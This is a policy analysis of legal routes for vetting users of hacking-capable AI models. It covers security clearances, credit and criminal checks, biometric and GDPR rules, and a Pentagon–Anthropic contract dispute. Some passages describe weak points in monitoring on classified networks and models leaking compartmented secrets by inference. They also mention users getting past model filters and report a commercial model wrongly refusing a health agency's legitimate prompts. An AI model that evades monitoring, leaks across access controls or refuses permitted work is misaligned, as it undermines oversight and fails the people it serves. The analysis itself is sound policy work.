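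Applicants give that consent, and much more, when they sign the releases attached to the clearance form, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). Signing lets investigators get information from schools, landlords, employers, credit bureaus, shops and other sources. The release covers public social media posts but doesn't require applicants to give their passwords, and hospitals may want a separate form. The release overrides earlier confidentiality agreements and lasts as long as the person needs a clearance.

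Lying on the form is a crime. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly making a false statement that matters to a federal decision. The law applies even if the applicant did not swear an oath, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*.

An AI company could ask applicants to sign the same release, but a police department would have no duty to answer it. Lying to a company isn't normally a federal false statement under section 1001. It may be fraud, and forging a passport is itself a crime, but prosecutors would usually need more than an untrue answer on a form. Section 1001 might apply to applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access, because the US government reviews them and a lie could mislead federal officials, but this is unsettled.

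### FBI files

Outside law enforcement, the FBI can share criminal records only where a law allows it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Criminal History Record Information for Non-criminal Justice Purposes* (2024) explains. Congress has passed such laws for people who work in schools, care for the elderly or want jobs as private security guards, but not for people who want to use an AI model capable of hacking.

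States can also order FBI checks for jobs and licences under a state statute that the US Attorney General has approved. The FBI has said that the statute must require fingerprints and that the records go to government officials. A state that licensed penetration testers could therefore probably get FBI checks on them without a new federal law. The licensing office would see the records, and an AI company could ask to see the licence instead.

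Criminal records are often incomplete. According to the Congressional Research Service, a past Justice Department analysis found that half of the FBI's records lacked the final outcome of the case. State databases had outcomes for 69% of arrests. A record can therefore show that police arrested someone for computer fraud but not that prosecutors dropped the charge. American records also contain little about an applicant who has always lived in Brazil.

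Anyone can get their own FBI record by sending in fingerprints and a fee, so a company might require applicants to request theirs and hand it over. That would get around the limits Congress set, and a forged copy would be hard to spot. Britain has made it a crime for businesses to demand police records obtained this way as a condition of service.

### Credit reports and commercial checks

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers credit reports and most criminal record checks sold by commercial firms. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* lists the only reasons a firm may supply a report. These include lending, insurance, employment, and a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the consumer started.

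An application for trusted access looks like such a transaction, but *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 2011 report by Federal Trade Commission staff, interprets the phrase as covering only dealings that are mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A hobbyist who tests her own router might qualify, but a professional bug bounty hunter probably wouldn't. The staff's interpretation doesn't bind courts, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now writes most of the rules, so the question remains open.

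A company can avoid that argument by getting the person's written consent. The commission's staff thought the sentence "I authorize you to procure a consumer report on me" was enough. They rejected a form on which people acknowledged that reports "may be obtained", because it gave notice without asking permission. An electronic signature can count, and a mouse click may too, depending on the circumstances. A company that plans to repeat the check, as in continuous vetting, should say so on the form.

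A credit check is one of the easiest parts of a clearance investigation for a company to copy lawfully. The main reason to leave it out is that debt is a weak predictor of whether someone will misuse an exploit.

A company that turns someone down because of a consumer report generally has to tell them, so that they can dispute mistakes. According to a notice from Experian, a credit bureau, this duty covers all business decisions that could have a negative effect on a consumer. The duty is less certain to cover professional applicants, because a court might treat their applications as purely commercial. Identity-check vendors often say their products aren't consumer reports, and whether a fraud score based on someone's history counts as one is disputed. If it does, OpenAI could not keep refusing to explain failed verifications that rest on such a score.

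Employers have stricter duties. They must disclose the check in a separate document, get written permission, and give the person a copy of the report before acting on it. In a national security investigation, an agency head can skip the advance copy by finding in writing that providing it would, for example, endanger someone or expose classified information. The agency must still provide the report afterwards.

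Anthropic leaves background checks on Red Team Access users to their employers and asks only for an attestation that the checks are in place. This is legally safer than collecting the background reports itself, because the law forbids obtaining or using one without a permitted purpose.

### Laws that protect only employees

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie detector tests to staff or job applicants. The Act doesn't mention customers, so an AI company could ask a customer such as a freelance researcher to take one, though few would agree. If the customer is a testing firm, the AI company could not sensibly ask it to give its own employees lie detector tests, because the firm would normally be breaking the law.

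Many states and cities also stop employers from asking about convictions early in the hiring process. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies generally can't ask until they have made a conditional job offer. None of these rules protects a customer, even one who needs the model to earn a living. AI companies could adopt the principle anyway by checking identity and work first, then asking only about convictions for computer crime, fraud and extortion.

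### Face scans

Several states regulate the software that compares a selfie with a photo ID. The strictest law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires a company to explain in writing why it is scanning someone's face and how long it will keep the scan, and to get a written release. The company must delete the scan once the scan has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

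People in Illinois can sue over violations, for $1,000 if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. A company that scanned 500 applicants there without written releases could owe $500,000 even if it was only careless. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Courts still disagree on when the Illinois law applies to companies based elsewhere, so it is simplest to follow it for everyone.

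### Applicants in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. Under Article 10, a company may handle data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law specifically allows it, so a user's consent alone isn't enough. National laws differ, so a company might be allowed to ask users about hacking convictions in some EU countries but not others.

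Searching news reports for users' convictions, the cheap substitute for continuous vetting, raises the same problem. A shared list of banned users might too. For example, OpenAI might tell Anthropic that it had banned someone for attacking a server. It is unsettled whether that would count as data about an offence if no police force or court had looked at the case.

The regulation also requires companies to collect no more than they need. A company can easily justify asking for proof of identity and employment before giving someone access to a model that can hack, but it can't easily justify asking about ex-spouses and foreign holidays. Using a face scan to identify someone usually requires their explicit consent. Regulators expect people to have a real choice, so a company may have to offer another way to prove identity, such as a video call.

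Article 22 limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal consequences or affect someone to a similar degree. A company can still use such decisions in some cases, for example with explicit consent, but it must let the person ask for a human review and contest the result. A researcher in Lisbon who needed Daybreak Blue for paid work could argue that an automatic refusal with no appeal broke this rule. OpenAI could reply that losing one software tool isn't serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

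The researcher has a reasonable case, but no ruling has settled the question for AI access. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, an identity-check vendor's automatic "fail" might count as an automated decision even if someone at OpenAI formally refused access.

### What the 2015 breach exposed

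Companies also have to protect whatever they lawfully collect. In 2015, hackers exposed files on over 22 million people, which belonged to federal employees and contractors' staff, according to Czyz. Clearance forms ask about relatives, friends, debts and past trouble, so the files described many people who had never applied for a clearance. A foreign intelligence service could use them to decide whom to approach and how to pressure them. Some of the files included fingerprints, which can't be replaced like a password.

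The Defense Department, which took over the computer systems, does not plan to retire the old infrastructure until fiscal 2028, about 13 years after the breach.

An AI company's files would be smaller, but they would show thieves who tests the defences of banks and hospitals, and for whom. Stolen passport images and selfies could also help an attacker pose as an approved tester at another provider, so a breach at one company could weaken screening at others.

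The best protection is to delete most of this material early. The table gives a rough judgement of how long a company should keep each kind of record. Local law may require shorter periods.

| Record | Why the company might need it later | How long to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passport image and selfie | To re-examine a suspected forgery | 30 days |
| Result, method and date of the check | To show that the check took place | Until access ends, plus a year |
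| Name and contact details | To trace the author of an exploit that turns up in an attack | Until access ends, plus a year |
| Scrambled passport number | To recognise a banned user who applies again | Until the ban ends, or with the account if there was no ban |
| Credit or criminal record report | To explain a refusal | Until the time for an appeal runs out |

The company should scramble passport numbers with a secret key, so that a thief can't recover them by guessing. If it deletes images after 30 days, investigators who discover a forgery ring six months later can't check them for other examples. But the images are the records most useful for impersonation, and the company can ask a user it suspects to verify again.

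None of this helps if the vendor that runs the identity check keeps its own copies. The contract should hold the vendor to the same deletion deadlines, bar it from training its software on the images without separate permission, and let the AI company audit the deletions.

### A yes or no from the FBI

A government can also run the check itself and give a private organisation only the answer. The United States does this for people who handle "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the bacteria that cause anthrax. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations in 2024, of which 17% were commercial and another 5% private.

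When a vaccine company wants a new biologist to work with anthrax, it first tells the programme that she has a legitimate need. She fills in a form and gives fingerprints, which go to the FBI. Analysts search criminal, immigration and terrorism records, Canadian police data, and mental health records from the departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). They also search classified FBI files, which can reveal ongoing investigations. The results go to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access. The company learns whether she was approved without seeing the files.

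The FBI compares the results with a list set by law. The list bars fugitives, illegal drug users, people without lawful immigration status, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also bars citizens of countries that the US has designated sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Officials have some discretion over people whom law enforcement or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

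According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, approval lasts up to three years, and another registered laboratory can accept it without a new check. The FBI watches for new arrests during that time. Someone who is refused has 180 days to appeal but stays barred until the appeal succeeds. When access ends, the programme removes the person's paperwork and fingerprints, which is a good example for AI companies.

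By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 of these checks and restricted 500 people, or one for every 177 checks. The share of people restricted must be higher, since many of the checks were renewals. The figures show that the government can run such a system for thousands of private and public workers at a time, though not how many of the 500 would have done any harm. There were 8,902 active approvals in 2024, comparable to the thousands of individuals OpenAI planned in April 2026 to admit to its own programme.

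Aviation is another precedent. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal law requires the Transportation Security Administration to check aviation workers who have security jobs or access to aircraft. Many of them work for private companies.

A similar check would suit the most dangerous tiers of AI access, but the list of disqualifications for pathogen work would need rewriting. The engineer whom Malone cleared in 2005, despite a felony conviction for hacking five companies, could not work with anthrax, because the list makes no allowance for how someone has changed. The FBI also restricts people who have used marijuana in the past year, even in states where it is legal. A list for AI models capable of hacking should cover recent computer crime, fraud, extortion and work for hostile intelligence services.

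Congress would first have to authorise the check. Applicants for the pathogen check must be physically in the United States with lawful status. The same rule would exclude most foreign security researchers, who would need another route, such as sponsorship by a known employer. The government would also gain a list of everyone who had applied to use the strongest hacking models, so the law should restrict what officials can do with the names and require them to delete the records when access ends.

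### Approval for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US administration took part in choosing a model's customers, which went beyond checking people. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown officials its release plans and the model's abilities. At their request, OpenAI began the release on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners.

OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each name individually. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not identify the customers. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models for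 up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished working out the details.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it "the long-term default". It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The restriction lasted 13 days. On 9 July OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026).

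The government had some reason for caution. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way someone might use the model or combine it with other tools, and a short trial with known customers is a sensible way to learn more. But OpenAI's objection is sound, even though the company had a commercial interest in selling to everyone. A biologist whom the pathogen programme turns away can look up the disqualifying conditions, find out which agency decided, and appeal, while a security firm left off the Sol list had no published criteria to meet and no announced way to ask for a review.

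That matters little for 13 days, but over several years it would let officials decide which of two competing security firms got the better tools, without explaining the choice to either. If the government wants a permanent role in approving users, Congress should specify which models the rules cover, what disqualifies an applicant, how quickly officials must decide, and who hears appeals.

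## Frontier models for cleared users on classified networks

Cleared staff at the Pentagon and in the intelligence agencies already use leading companies' AI models on classified networks. The government vets these users, so the AI companies don't have to. But a clearance only determines who may use a model, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what those users could do with it.

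### Which models, and for whom

In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude the same year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced these models publicly that June. The Pentagon also used Claude to analyse intelligence data in a system called Maven, according to a BBC report that Prensa Libre published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

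In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes built under these contracts became the basis of the AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

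By June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). In September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, and described early use of frontier models tuned for the military (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The original deadline was about the end of August, but Claude's integration into several systems slowed its removal, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

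The public evidence about the replacements is strongest for OpenAI, because The Intercept's documents include the company's contract for classified networks. As of September, the government had not released the equivalent papers for the other companies. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Being on that portal doesn't prove that a model also runs on Secret or Top Secret networks. The number of cleared users is apparently not public.

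### What changes when the users are cleared

Models for cleared users refuse fewer requests than ordinary models, which may decline to discuss a weapon or a document marked secret even though an intelligence analyst has to discuss both. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had similar trouble in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed more than the commercial policy, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

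The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to go further and supply a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement hours later. It is unclear what the final contract requires.

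The table compares Claude Gov, as the Pentagon used it, with Anthropic's commercial programme for security testers.

| | Cyber Verification Program | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who vets the users | Anthropic and the customer | The government |
| Who can read prompts | Anthropic, which generally retains data | Not Anthropic |
| Automated monitoring | Can block a request | Records a risk score that Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything |
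| Enforcing the usage rules | Anthropic can end access | Anthropic has only its contract |
| Changing the model | Anthropic can replace it | Anthropic can supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first |

Commercial users accept more monitoring by Anthropic in return for looser safeguards. On classified networks, Anthropic loosened the safeguards but could not see how its models were used, so it had to rely on the government to keep the logs, review them and act on them. That may be reasonable when the main worry is a rogue employee, since agencies already monitor their own networks. But it gives an AI company no way to find out whether the agency itself is keeping to the contract.

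### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude Gov's usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language for three months. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits, which implied that Claude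 was essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on unrelated work. Under the law he cited, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

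The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit what the military does. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time if the military needed an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war.

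Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon was entitled to choose a supplier with fewer conditions, and commanders have good reason to avoid a model that might refuse an order during an operation. The argument about sabotage is much weaker. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the usage policy is only a promise by the customer, so it can't make a model fail. Training can build in refusals, but the Pentagon can test for them. Tests might miss a hidden flaw, though the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.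 On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She also noted that officials were still talking with Anthropic, a company they had called a threat, about how to use Mythos.

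An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable, rejected the claim of retaliation, and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The court had refused to suspend the designation in April, when it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

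On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

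The dispute was about what Claude could be used for, not whether its users were trustworthy. An officer with a spotless record could receive a lawful order to search Americans' location data in bulk, and the officer's clearance would not settle whether Claude should help. Vetting the company did not settle the dispute either. DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, while both disputed limits were in force. An AI company therefore needs to agree on permitted uses with each customer separately, however well the customer's staff have been vetted. It should also decide in advance which limits it would lose a contract over, since it has no other means of enforcing them on a classified network.

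### One model and many compartments

Need-to-know is harder to enforce when people get information from a model rather than files. Suppose one compartment holds the location of a secret radar, and another holds the dates when a new aircraft will fly past it. An engineer cleared only for the radar asks why the site will close for three days in May. A model with access to both compartments could reveal that the aircraft is coming. It could also infer this by combining details that look harmless separately, even if the engineer never mentions aircraft.

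The problem is most serious if a developer trains the model on both sets of files. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, have no access list. The developer can train the model to withhold the flight dates from certain users, but a determined user may get around this, as Amazon's researchers got around Fable's filters. For a military model tuned on compartmented files, the safe rule is to give access only to people cleared for all of those files.

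Ordinary use carries less risk. A deployed Claude model doesn't change as people use it, so a secret entered by one user can't appear in its answers to another unless software saves the conversation and includes it in the model's input again. A developer could also pass secrets on by training a later model on stored conversations.

Permission-aware retrieval keeps secrets out of the model's weights. The files stay in a database, where each passage is labeled with its compartment. When the engineer asks her question, software checks which compartments she may read and searches only those. It gives the model the passages it finds, so the model never receives the flight dates. This is safer than searching everything and removing secrets from the finished answer, because a filter could miss a paraphrase. A security officer can also end the engineer's access from her next question onwards.

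Retrieval can still expose files the user shouldn't see if someone labels a file incorrectly, or if an AI agent searches under its own account, which can open more files than the engineer's. If the agent saves a summary of material from two compartments, the summary needs both labels. An access list is also broader than need-to-know. Jack Teixeira read intelligence his job didn't require, and a model could have summarised it for him in minutes. The software could reduce this risk by comparing questions with the user's assigned work and reporting unusual ones.

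Separate instances give stronger protection because each compartment has its own copy of the model, with its own files, memory and logs. A mistake in one copy is then less likely to expose another compartment. But analysts often need several compartments at once. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), and an agency could need dozens of copies even though most combinations would have no users. Strict separation would also prevent the models from finding connections between compartments, the kind of failure that investigators criticised after the September 11 attacks. An agency could let one copy search everything and send its findings only to a few officials cleared for all of it, who would decide who else should be told.

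The best arrangement is probably to train the model without compartmented material, use retrieval that checks each user's permissions for most files, and run separate instances for the few most sensitive programmes.

### What cleared users have done with the models

No confirmed case of a cleared user misusing one of these models, and no audit of their behaviour, seems to have become public. That is weak evidence that clearances work, because the government would probably classify any serious incident. Anthropic could not have reported one because it couldn't see the prompts or the risk scores. Misuse can also go unnoticed for months, as Asif Rahman's did.

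Even if cleared users had in fact never misused frontier models on classified networks, commercial providers could learn little from that, because a cleared user would have to smuggle an exploit out of an isolated network and has far more to lose than an approved commercial user.

The government could publish useful figures without revealing secrets. Claude Gov's monitoring already scored prompts for risk, so an inspector general could report how many people used the model, how many prompts scored high, and how many of those broke the rules. If 20,000 users had no violations in a year, and reviewers would have caught any that occurred, the true annual violation rate would probably be below 1 in 6,700 users. AI companies could compare that rate with the one among their own approved users.

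### A clearance as a fast track

OpenAI or Anthropic could let applicants with an active clearance skip part of the commercial vetting. The government has already paid to check these people far more thoroughly than either company could. The company would still have to ask about the applicant's work and clients.

An AI company would also need a way to confirm a user's clearance, because it can't search the government's clearance databases and an applicant or a dishonest employer could lie. It would be better for DCSA to tell the company, yes or no, whether an applicant is cleared, with the applicant's consent, much as the pathogen programme tells a laboratory whether a worker has passed. The company would have to ask again every month or so to catch people who had changed jobs. Some cleared people also can't reveal where they work.

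A fast track for cleared users would leave out most of the people who need one, including foreign citizens, open-source volunteers and most hospital security teams. It would also exclude people who lost a clearance over debts or relatives abroad, and it would favour staff at defence contractors.

The benefit to honest applicants would be modest. In the earlier example, the company's checks wrongly refused 999 of 50,000 applicants. If a tenth of the applicants held clearances and skipped those checks, about 100 fewer honest people would be refused, but the other 900 or so still would be. The fast track would also give attackers a new way to get access, since a person like Peter Williams could use it.

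Anthropic's Specialized Access is the best place to try using clearances to vet users. The government already reviews the small teams in that tier, and some of their members probably hold clearances through other work. For the ordinary tiers, a clearance should be one optional form of proof, alongside a known employer or a public record of finding flaws, and it shouldn't move anyone ahead of a hospital waiting for an answer.
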